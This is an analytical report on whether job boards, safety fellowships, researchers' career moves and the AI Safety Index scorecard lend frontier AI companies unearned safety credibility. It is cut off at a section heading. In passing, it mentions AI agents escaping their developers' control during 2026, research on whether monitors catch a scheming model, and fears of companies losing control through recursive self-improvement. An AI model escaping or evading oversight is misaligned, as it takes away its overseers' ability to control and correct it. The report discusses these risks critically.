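A listing can improve a company's staff only if someone applies who would not have applied anyway. One commenter on Arnold's post doubted that a listing would bring OpenAI the right extra applicants, because the company is so famous that anyone who first learns from a job board that it is hiring probably knows too little to contribute to safety there. The commenter suspected that the listing would mainly sway people who already knew about OpenAI and were hesitating, and that their trust in 80,000 Hours would be the reason.

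People know less about particular vacancies than this argument assumes. A security engineer at a bank has heard of OpenAI, but may not know that protecting its models from theft is a job, or that people worried about AI want someone good to do it. The board can tell her this without improving her opinion of the company. The point about hesitant applicants is harder to answer, because if a listing persuades them to apply by settling their doubts about the employer, it does so by conveying the approval that 80,000 Hours says it isn't giving.

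Field experiments suggest that a good cause attracts applicants. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List created a firm and hired people for data-entry work. They varied the wage and whether they presented the work as socially oriented. Among more than 1,100 job seekers, the social message raised the number of applicants by 25 percent, about as much as a 36 percent increase in pay. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately.

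In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) reports randomized experiments in two online marketplaces for short-term work, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Elance. Prospective workers who were told about their employer's social responsibility were willing to do the job for less money.

If something similar is true of AI companies, a reputation for doing good would bring them more and better candidates, perhaps for lower pay. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, evidently thinks the companies agree. In fall 2026 he argued that fierce competition for talent forces them to "try to seem like the good guys".

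However, both experiments tested employers' statements about themselves, not job listings by an outside organization. A listing could have a larger effect because it comes from an outsider. It could also have a much smaller effect, because applicants to a brand-new data-entry firm knew little else about it, whereas a researcher considering Anthropic has read about it for years and may be choosing a career rather than a few hours' work. The experiments make it plausible that listings affect who applies to AI companies, but we can't use them to estimate how much.

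### Who would have had the job otherwise

Defenders of listings can argue that a safety-minded applicant who gets a job through one displaces somebody less careful. The company was going to fill the job anyway, so it might as well hire someone who worries about catastrophe.

80,000 Hours itself is wary of arguments from replaceability, and its article gives little weight to the excuse that taking a slightly harmful job makes no difference because someone else would have taken it. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. Fast hiring and high salaries also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so an extra candidate may add to the work done without displacing anyone.

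The same reasoning helps the case for listing jobs that really do reduce risk. A rough calculation with invented figures shows what the benefit depends on. Suppose the board lists 40 vacancies at a company and changes who gets hired for four of them, and each of the four new people does 20 percent more good than the runner-up would have. The gain is 0.8 of one runner-up's work. If one of those jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, the gain rises to at least 1.6, because all of that hire's work is additional. But if one of the four left a nonprofit that cannot replace her, and she was doing as much good there as a runner-up would do at the company, the original gain of 0.8 becomes a loss of 0.2.

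A lot therefore depends on how hard the jobs are to fill and what the new hires would have done instead. 80,000 Hours thinks some of the safety jobs are very hard to fill, because they require rare skills and sometimes many years of experience. It also says that nonprofits, universities and government institutes now offer many more good alternatives than they used to, often with less risk of doing harm. These employers recruit from the same small group of people as the AI companies.

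The board's narrower policy weakens the displacement argument for its listings. A safety-minded applicant for a safety team competes mostly with other safety-minded applicants, so she is unlikely to keep out someone reckless. In information security, the runner-up may have no opinion about AI risk but can guard a model just as well. Displacing a careless person would matter most in jobs that make models more powerful or decide when to release them. The board no longer lists jobs that make models more powerful, because even a careful person in such a job speeds up the company. The case for the current listings therefore has to rest mainly on the value of the work and the skill of the hire.

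Applicants also don't always end up in the job they saw on the board. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles during the hiring process. Even a board that screens its listings perfectly can therefore supply a company with staff for work the board would not have listed.

### Real safety jobs and relabeled ones

Arnold asked Barnes how he would know if OpenAI were advertising jobs as "alignment" that did nothing for safety. Arnold picked a research role then on the board and estimated a 60 percent chance that it was really capabilities work with a little lip service to alignment. Another commenter was about 55 percent confident that a typical OpenAI "safety" role had much to do with preventing catastrophe, and about 25 percent confident that it did more good than harm in that respect.

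Barnes said he rejected some OpenAI jobs with "safety" in the description because he was not confident they were safety-focused. For the rest, he increasingly considered which team the job was on. He was enthusiastic about the alignment and catastrophic-risk preparation teams, and less sure about a third team, whose safety work might blend into product work. He did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of these teams to be straightforward lies, but he would reconsider if a team's published research stopped matching its description.

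That test is sensible but slow, since research can take a year to appear, and a company that keeps its best results secret may publish little. It also would not have caught the recent failure at OpenAI. The superalignment team's description was probably honest, and its members plainly cared about the problem. They resigned because, by their account, the company did not give them the means to work on it. No job advertisement would have revealed that. Arnold was right that a job board has to judge whether a company will support a team as well as what the team intends to do.

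A more recent listing shows how little a job title can reveal about the work. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers nonprofit, Probably Good, has advertised an OpenAI job called "Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety". One version of the card describes building safety measures against loss of control, including tests of whether monitoring can catch a scheming model. In June 2026, the board summarized a job with the same title as developing frameworks for "safe, scalable AI self-improvement". The first sounds like work to keep AI under control, while the second could mean helping OpenAI do what 80,000 Hours calls a gamble. The two summaries may well describe the same work, but a reader who saw only one would form quite a different idea of it depending on which one it was.

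Some work can both reduce risk and speed up AI development. The 80,000 Hours article gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, and it has made models easier to control. It has arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is a better product. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does. The case for listing information security jobs is clearer, because keeping a dangerous model from thieves is useful even if its owner is irresponsible. Arnold still preferred that those listings be removed too, but he chose not to press the point.

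### Listing a job without vouching for the employer

80,000 Hours' stated bar for listings applies to jobs, but some critics replied that readers would still take a listing as approval of the company. One such commenter said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10 percent of visitors believed the board was more or less endorsing the organizations. Such a survey would be cheap and a much better guide than anyone's intuition, but neither side had that data.

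In the meantime, there are reasons to side with the critics. 80,000 Hours rewrote its FAQ and the board's tagline in response to an earlier complaint that visitors mistook career-building jobs for high-impact ones. The person who complained was mostly satisfied by September 2023, but had earlier doubted that people read the FAQ and suggested watching some of them use the site. Evidence on disclaimers in other fields suggests that a sentence in an FAQ is unlikely to undo an impression. 80,000 Hours also warns job-seekers in the FAQ that working for a harmful organization can "unintentionally signal support" for what it does. A careers organization that publicly recommends such a job can surely signal support too.

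The current note on Anthropic goes well beyond a disclaimer, though. Saying that a listing is not an endorsement leaves readers to form their own opinion of the company, but "gambling with our future" is already a damning opinion. Readers who believe the note should think less of Anthropic than most people do, so for them, at least, the listing doesn't give the company unearned credit.

One commenter in 2024 foresaw a different problem with warnings. If a trusted organization calls a company dangerous and still recommends a job there, readers may conclude that the job must be extraordinarily important. That would improve the job's reputation more than the company's, which is close to what 80,000 Hours wants. But people seldom think of a job separately from the employer, and someone who has decided that her future work is vital has a motive to think well of the company.

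The warning also reaches only some of the audience. People who skim the directory see the neutral description and a long list of safety roles. Someone who only hears that "80,000 Hours lists Anthropic" learns even less. During the 2024 dispute, one participant compared the nonprofit to a credit-rating agency, which fails at its job if it cannot publish a bad rating. Another largely agreed but favored courteous language, partly because open hostility toward a company could make life harder for people who find jobs there through the board. The current wording is much closer to the first view, but readers have to click through from the list to see it.

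Outsiders might also wonder whether 80,000 Hours can judge Anthropic freely. Its article discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company. This tie could make staff more lenient toward Anthropic without their realizing it. The harsh note is some evidence that it hasn't, at least lately. But in 2024 the board narrowed its OpenAI listings because of that company's conduct, while Arnold's case for dropping Anthropic as well got much less attention. OpenAI's behavior that spring is enough to explain the difference, so the tie is a reason for caution but not proof of bias.

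Other boards are less careful. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board labels the OpenAI self-improvement job a route to "direct high impact on an important cause", which is a stronger recommendation than the "positive signal" that 80,000 Hours says a listing provides. The board gets most of its listings from other boards, so one busy reviewer's decision can look like two independent recommendations.

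AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs* page, part of a small site still in its test phase, is looser still. It advertises roles "focused on reducing risks from advanced AI systems", but its 237 listings included a job at xAI building infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that companies use to make models more capable. The job summary mentions evaluating models and improving their performance. The site's stated scope includes frontier labs as well as safety and governance, so the job may fit the site, but it doesn't obviously fit the page's title. A visitor who assumes that every board with "AI safety" in its name applies something like the 80,000 Hours test would think better of xAI because of this listing, though no one had decided that the company deserved it.

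Boards are also much better at raising a company's standing than at lowering it. 80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listed job as a positive signal and an unlisted one as neutral. That is fair for a small charity the staff may never have heard of, but less so for Meta or xAI, which they certainly know about and whose absence probably reflects an unexplained judgment. Boards can also remove listings without saying so. Barnes once took down those of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, after reading news about it, and did not announce the change. He suspected that most effective altruism organizations were also opposed to working with Manifund again but had not said so. If a board quietly dropped an AI company, the company would lose some applicants, but people who already thought better of it because of the listings would have no reason to change their minds.

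## Fellowships and training programs that send people to AI companies

A fellowship can influence where someone works next far more than a listing on a job board, where a visitor may spend a few minutes. It lasts three or four months, pays participants, pairs them with a mentor and stays on their résumés.

### Who runs the programs and who pays

MATS, the largest independent program, had 446 alumni by early 2026. Its fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory, they get $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing, and the program "frequently converts into lab roles". MATS's donors include Coefficient Giving, which also funds 80,000 Hours, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

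About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS says a language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest. The top 600 or so then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. About 120 got offers, or one in 18 of the original applicants. The mentors therefore make the final choice, and they include staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as at nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute.

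Anthropic selects, mentors and pays the people in its own fellowship. It announced the fellowship as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on AI safety research. When the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) advertised the next round in September 2026, the fellowship lasted four months and had five tracks: safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and "ML Systems & Performance". The last two sound like work that could make models more capable, though fellows may well do safety research in them. According to the advertisement, applicants to every track should be interested in Anthropic's mission of reducing the "potentially catastrophic consequences" of advanced AI. cleverhack cites an acceptance rate of about 1.6 percent, which would make the program much harder to get into than MATS.

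Smaller independent programs work much like MATS. LASR Labs in London puts fellows in small teams for 13 weeks and pays each £15,000, while the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months. MATS has started a residency for researchers with their own long-term plans. The residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and lets up to 30 people a year do well-paid safety work without joining an AI company, although some of their advisors work at one.

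### Where the alumni go

MATS says that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs has claimed in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni do. Neither figure shows how many of those jobs are at frontier AI companies.

The numbers in a newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, are hard to believe. MATS puts between 50 and 100 percent of each cohort's respondents at a "frontier lab" and between 83 and 100 percent at an "AI safety org", which means many people must be in both categories. Only 123 alumni answered, some cohorts had fewer than ten respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

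A manual review of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, found that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. This was a quick estimate that relied partly on AI tools and personal judgment. It also excludes people on safety teams, who probably do the most for a company's reputation.

Some alumni go on to make models more capable. In an early MATS survey, 1.4 percent of respondents said they worked on capabilities. Counting late replies, three early alumni gave that answer, and two of them were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training. In MATS's longer-run career data, about eight alumni have safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The share in capabilities is much larger than in the early survey, though still a small minority.

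None of these figures measures the programs' effect. The main programs have not published comparisons with the applicants they narrowly rejected, so nobody knows how many fellows would have joined Anthropic anyway. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, replies that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. That goal is reasonable, but the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found such jobs without help.

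### How a program can improve a company's image

A fellow who spends three months with a thoughtful mentor from Anthropic may come to think that Anthropic is a thoughtful company. Mentors' influence on fellows' careers is well documented. When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, 21 named a reference from their mentor and 24 named professional connections. The idea that mentors also change what fellows think of the mentors' companies is a guess, based on the halo effect in other settings. If they do, some of the change may be justified, since a fellow can learn a lot about a company, including its faults, from someone who works there.

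Mentors could also make MATS more cautious about criticizing AI companies. MATS does not pay them, and Kidd calls them its main client. Because it needs volunteers from Anthropic and OpenAI, it has a reason to avoid offending either company. Kidd has still criticized the industry. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that companies are at the frontier mainly "to make money" and called the current race "very reckless". He blamed a failure of coordination that he said governments should fix, and he avoided singling out any company.

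Programs can also improve a company's image by the way they count success. If MATS counts a job on Anthropic's alignment team as a job in AI safety, it is describing the job correctly. But a donor or student who sees Anthropic listed among the employers of successful alumni may conclude that Anthropic is itself an AI safety organization. Critics of job boards worry about the same inference from role to employer, and no one has measured it in either case. Calling the job AI safety work may also overstate how much it helps safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that some safety work also speeds up AI development, and Kidd went further, telling The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". On that view, even a placement on a safety team may help a company develop AI faster.

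The alumni and other well-known researchers can lend a company credibility just by joining it. Someone outside the field might reason that a person who has spent years warning about AI would not work for a reckless company. The evidence for this effect is better than for the other two, because one such person has written at length about what his move would signal, and readers have replied.

### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining

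The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he led a team studying how dangerous AI might be. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

He thinks the work matters and that he is unusually well suited to it. He thinks, with some hesitation, that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can study dangerous behavior in the strongest models, set an example for the industry and give the public credible evidence of danger, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He weighs this against its part in speeding up the AI race. He argues that his own job there could be worth doing even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall.

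Carlsmith sees the credibility he lends Anthropic as a drawback of working there. He worries that safety-minded people who join AI companies "signal an inaccurate degree of endorsement", leading others to trust the companies too much, and he wrote his post partly to prevent that. He means to endorse Anthropic a little, since he would be less comfortable working for some of its competitors. But he says that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic could play an important role in this, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

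Anyone who reads Joe Carlsmith's whole post will know pretty well how much he endorses Anthropic. But the post takes about half an hour to read aloud and has 25 footnotes. Many people will hear only that he now works there, so his caveats can't correct what they infer.

Those who did read it disagreed about what it showed. One commenter called Carlsmith exceptionally thoughtful and felt good about his move. Another thought he had written a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and then talked himself into working there. A third hoped he could help outsiders decide how far to trust the company. If he can, his later judgments may matter more than his decision to join. They will also be harder to interpret, because he says he won't feel bound to defend Anthropic or to speak out whenever he disagrees with it. We could therefore infer very little from his silence, though some people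 will surely take it as approval.

Carlsmith also negotiated how freely he could speak. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He accepted company shares and promised to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if the shares lost value. One reader asked why he would take them, since his job might require him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith acknowledges the risk that money will distort his judgment. Because he disclosed the shares, readers can allow for that risk, but they can't tell how much to allow.

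### Yoshua Bengio's case for leaving

Eleven months later, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's models. He says he isn't judging people who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.

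He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each American company's argument that it must get there before its rivals. He does not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. He also warns from experience, having played down the risks for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. Somebody with an interesting job at Anthropic could easily make the same mistake, and Carlsmith also worries that working there could distort his own views.

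Bengio is mostly concerned with what people are helping to build, and much less with what others infer from their presence at the companies. Yet his advice could have its largest effect on the companies' credibility. Anthropic can probably replace one safety researcher, but if half of a respected team left, it would have to explain the departures to customers, regulators and future applicants. However, the people who left would probably be the ones most willing to object to a dangerous release. Losing them might make the company's reputation more accurate but its conduct worse.

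Bengio is also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Researchers who take his advice might well end up working for him, so he isn't a neutral party. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and LawZero has no shareholders to enrich.

Although their advice differs, Carlsmith and Bengio both think AI could end in catastrophe. Carlsmith even supports a coordinated halt to building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. They disagree about how much good a safety-minded person can do while the race continues. Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business, but believes it can do plenty of good when the sacrifice is smaller. Bengio thinks the heads of the companies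 have shown by their actions that they will not slow down. He was also writing after a year of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, which Carlsmith could not have taken into account. What the companies do when safety becomes expensive is probably the best evidence about which of them is right.

### Insiders who take their credibility back

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who said he joined Anthropic because of its safety reputation, spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He did not work on safety at Anthropic. If his account of why he joined is right, the company's safety reputation helped it hire someone to make its models more capable.

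Coxon resigned in September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). He was leaving the industry, as *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported, so no rival company could present him as a convert.

Others had left with warnings before, including Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and wrote in February that "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) noted that he referred to the company only vaguely and did not say why he was leaving. September was different, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, because important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

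One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he also wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best". Newton counted another 41 million views for this post. Someone who read the whole post would understand fairly accurately that Hubinger was vouching for his colleagues' intentions while denying that they had the problem under control.

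Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before publishing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), in which he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the companies' systems, so he would now lend his credibility to an evaluator instead of an AI company.

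These cases show that insiders can withdraw their support, but not that they usually do. Someone who works at Anthropic adds a little to its reputation every day without saying anything. To take that back, she has to leave or speak up, and people have to notice. Many who leave quietly for family reasons or a better job will never correct the impression that they approved of the company.

It is also hard to tell how much the resignation hurt Anthropic. Newton described Anthropic that week as a $965 billion company, and investors valued it at nearly twice that on its first day of trading in November. Coxon's resignation clearly didn't deter most of them. Too much else happened in those two months to say whether the price would have been higher if he hadn't resigned, and a share price wouldn't show whether safety researchers had become less willing to apply.

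### Ties of money and staff

Many of the people who fund these programs have known Anthropic's leaders for years. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise, common among effective altruists, to give away at least a tenth of their income. He once advised Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with its cofounder Holden Karnofsky, who is now Daniela Amodei's husband. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky said he was leaving Open Philanthropy because he no longer had much to do with its grants. He joined Anthropic in 2025, some months before Carlsmith did.

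The financial ties go beyond the Anthropic shares that Daniela Amodei and Carlsmith hold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round. He has therefore helped to pay for a program whose alumni Anthropic hires. Now that the company's shares trade publicly, staff may donate some of their gains, and charities that train safety researchers would be natural recipients. Those charities' budgets could then rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

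Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The second criticism is about beliefs, so it would apply even if no effective altruists owned shares in AI companies.

The best reply to the first charge is that the same donors also pay the companies' critics. Open Philanthropy helped fund the first $30 million that LawZero raised (Fortune, 2025), and LawZero's founder now tells safety-minded staff at the companies to quit. 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy also funds, still wrote a harsh note on Anthropic. Many of the ties also have an innocent explanation. Only a few people took the dangers of AI seriously ten or fifteen years ago, and most of them knew each other. Some later started companies, and others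 ran charities or gave away money.

This reply shows that the ties have not silenced everyone, but they may still have had some influence, which could be as slight as a grantmaker assuming that an old friend means well. The marriage, the shares, the job moves and the grants are all on record, but none proves that a funder or a program made a particular decision in Anthropic's favor. Finding that out would require knowing which proposals critical of Anthropic the funders turned down, and why.

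Outsiders can't check much of this. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of what MATS achieves but has never published them. He wants an independent evaluator for AI safety programs and says he would fund one himself if that didn't create an obvious conflict of interest for MATS.

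## Safety rankings and scorecards of AI companies

Organizations that grade AI companies on safety can't deny that they are judging the companies, whereas 80,000 Hours can say that it endorses jobs and not employers, and MATS can say that it only trains people. Scorecards should therefore be the least misleading kind of endorsement. The organizations behind them explain their criteria and can publicly give a company a bad mark, which job boards rarely do. But people may still remember only the rank, or treat a good score on one narrow test as a verdict on the whole company.

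### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, publishes the broadest scorecard, the AI Safety Index, twice a year. It hopes the index will put "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. The fourth edition came out in July 2026.

For that edition, staff chose nine companies, mainly based on which had highly capable models in April and were still investing in new ones. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek, a Chinese company, although it had no model in the top ten at the time. Coming last in the Index therefore means doing worse than eight other prominent developers. Smaller companies get no grade, whatever their safety practices.

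Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, divided into six domains. These are the domains, with the grades of the top three companies:

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, safety incidents, military use | B- | C | C |
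| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published policy on finding and handling dangerous capabilities | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, risks and incidents, and positions on regulation | B+ | B- | B- |

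Most of the evidence came from public sources such as research papers, company policies and news reports. To fill some of the gaps, the Future of Life Institute sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't grade what companies don't disclose, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

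Seven outside experts, all volunteers, reviewed the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, who coauthored the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give the indicators within each domain. The institute told them to grade against absolute standards rather than on a curve. It averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or some gave an A and others an F.

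On the institute's scale, a B- is worth 2.7 points, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, 0.04 points short of a B-, and got a C+, so the institute evidently rounds down. OpenAI scored 2.28, 0.02 points short of a C+, and got a C on the scorecard, although one passage in the full report lists it as a C+. Differences this small mean little when the underlying grades are a few people's judgments, but journalists are much more likely to report the letter than the decimals.

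### What first place is worth

The reviewers had good reasons to put Anthropic ahead of its rivals. They judged its safety framework the most detailed. Anthropic was the only company of the nine to publish both the standing instructions it gives its model and a full description of how the model should behave. It had also been more cooperative than OpenAI or Google DeepMind on safety regulation. The Index therefore supports crediting Anthropic with better practices than most of its competitors.

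The reviewers also harshly criticized Anthropic. It had once committed to pausing development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, but now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar commitments, and the panel found this trend the most troubling development. Another reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit", though its framework promises some third-party checks.

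The panel also criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei has said he doesn't know how the military used Anthropic's system in that case. The panel may have judged Anthropic more harshly than its rivals on military work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped their bans on military use since 2024, but reviewers explicitly weighed such work only in Anthropic's grade.

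Existential safety was every company's weakest domain, or tied for weakest. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward recursive self-improvement at the risk of permanently losing control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". A D+, which is a passing grade in most American classrooms, seems generous for a company building something this dangerous without an explicit strategy for controlling it.

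According to the institute, Anthropic leads five of the six domains, including existential safety. That domain covers the risk that most worries the reviewers, and Anthropic leads it with a D+.

A ranking alone shows none of this. If every company's score were cut in half, Anthropic would still be first, with 1.33 points and a D+. Companies can also rise in the ranking without improving. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grade of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, a D-. In July 2026, it got another D- but came sixth of nine, because xAI and DeepSeek had fallen below it and Mistral, a newcomer to the Index, scored even lower.

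One reviewer linked safety-washing to how companies define dangerous capabilities. If the definitions are too narrow, companies can promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they are only marginally safer with respect to the largest risks. A ranking can help them do this even if every grade in it is fair.

### What happens if the lowest grade sets the limit

An average lets a company make up for a terrible grade in one domain with good grades in others. A stricter rule would cap the overall grade at the company's lowest domain grade. The last column applies that rule to the Future of Life Institute's published grades:

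| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Best domain | Overall grade if capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
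| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

Anthropic loses its lead over OpenAI under the cap, and six companies fail instead of three. All nine companies' capped grades are the same as their existential-safety grades.

The argument for a cap is that safety practices often can't substitute for one another. Publishing a model's instructions is useful, but it won't help a company that loses control of the model. Engineers wouldn't rate a bridge by averaging a cracked support with excellent guardrails. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has little reason to care that Anthropic is good at sharing information.

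But a cap discards a lot of information. Meta has published a safety framework and pays people to report flaws that could lead to catastrophe, while reviewers found that Mistral dismissed the largest risks, yet both get an F. Neither could raise its capped grade by treating whistleblowers better. The cap also makes the grade depend entirely on existential safety, the domain that has the least evidence and the most disagreement among experts about what a good plan would be. A reader who considers extinction far-fetched would reasonably object to such a grade.

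One compromise is to keep the average but give existential safety more weight. If it counted for half of the overall grade instead of a sixth, Anthropic would drop from a C+ to a C. The overall grade therefore depends partly on the choice of weights, and weighting the domains equally is also a choice. The institute prints all six domain grades under the overall one, so readers of the full table can apply their own rule, but people who hear about the Index secondhand can't.

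### How the grades have changed since 2024

The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in the first edition of its safety scorecard, in late 2024, and has since added more. In the two most recent editions, from December 2025 and July 2026, no company got above a C+. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta improved its overall letter grade, while three stayed the same and four got worse. xAI and DeepSeek fell furthest, each from a D to an F. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition.

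Some of the decline may come from changes to the Index. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could easily lower a company's grade, and one reviewer was new. But the other 35 indicators carried over from the previous edition, so the two sets of grades are roughly comparable.

The unchanged grades are more puzzling. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally and kept its C+. Its safety framework still got the best grade in its domain, even though Anthropic had removed that commitment from it. Perhaps better practices elsewhere made up for the loss, or the score fell by too little to change the letter. Someone following only Anthropic's overall grade would have missed the change, which the panel considered the worst news of the year.

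A company's grade may also stay the same while the danger from its models grows. The Index grades what companies do about risk, but the risk also depends on how powerful their models are. Precautions that would have been adequate for the models of 2024 may be far from enough for models that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. When the July edition came out, Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

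### Marks for saying the right things

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade in information sharing. Openness about risks is valuable, and outsiders could hardly grade the companies without it. But some of the indicators are based on what a company says, such as whether its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could do well on both and still be reckless about releasing models.

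One of the Future of Life Institute's main findings in July was that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, so stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet much of the institute's own evidence consists of documents in which companies describe their practices and commitments. Reviewers did lower grades where they saw a contradiction. Meta, for example, has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but lost marks for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticizing the company. But reviewers can only do this when the contradiction becomes public, often because a journalist or a former employee has revealed it.

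One of the four existential-safety indicators covers support for outside safety researchers, including mentorships, funding and access to models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who mentor MATS fellows may therefore improve their employers' grades as well as their reputations among the fellows. That is fair if the mentoring leads to useful research, but someone who sees Anthropic's name on a fellowship page and then sees its grade might give the company credit twice for the same mentoring.

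Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the Index penalizes companies that let customers download and modify their models, and that those customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This argument has some merit for a bank that wants a customer-service bot, but it is much weaker for a dangerous model, because anyone who can add safeguards to a downloaded model can usually remove them too.

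Axios also pointed out that several reviewers are deeply worried about advanced AI. They are therefore likely to grade the whole industry harshly rather than give it unearned credit, but they could still favor those of the nine companies whose leaders share their worries. Mistral lost marks for playing down extreme risks, and someone who agrees with Mistral could say that the Index partly measures agreement with the panel. A defender of the Index could reply that a company can hardly prepare for a danger it doesn't believe in.

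### What other scorecards measure

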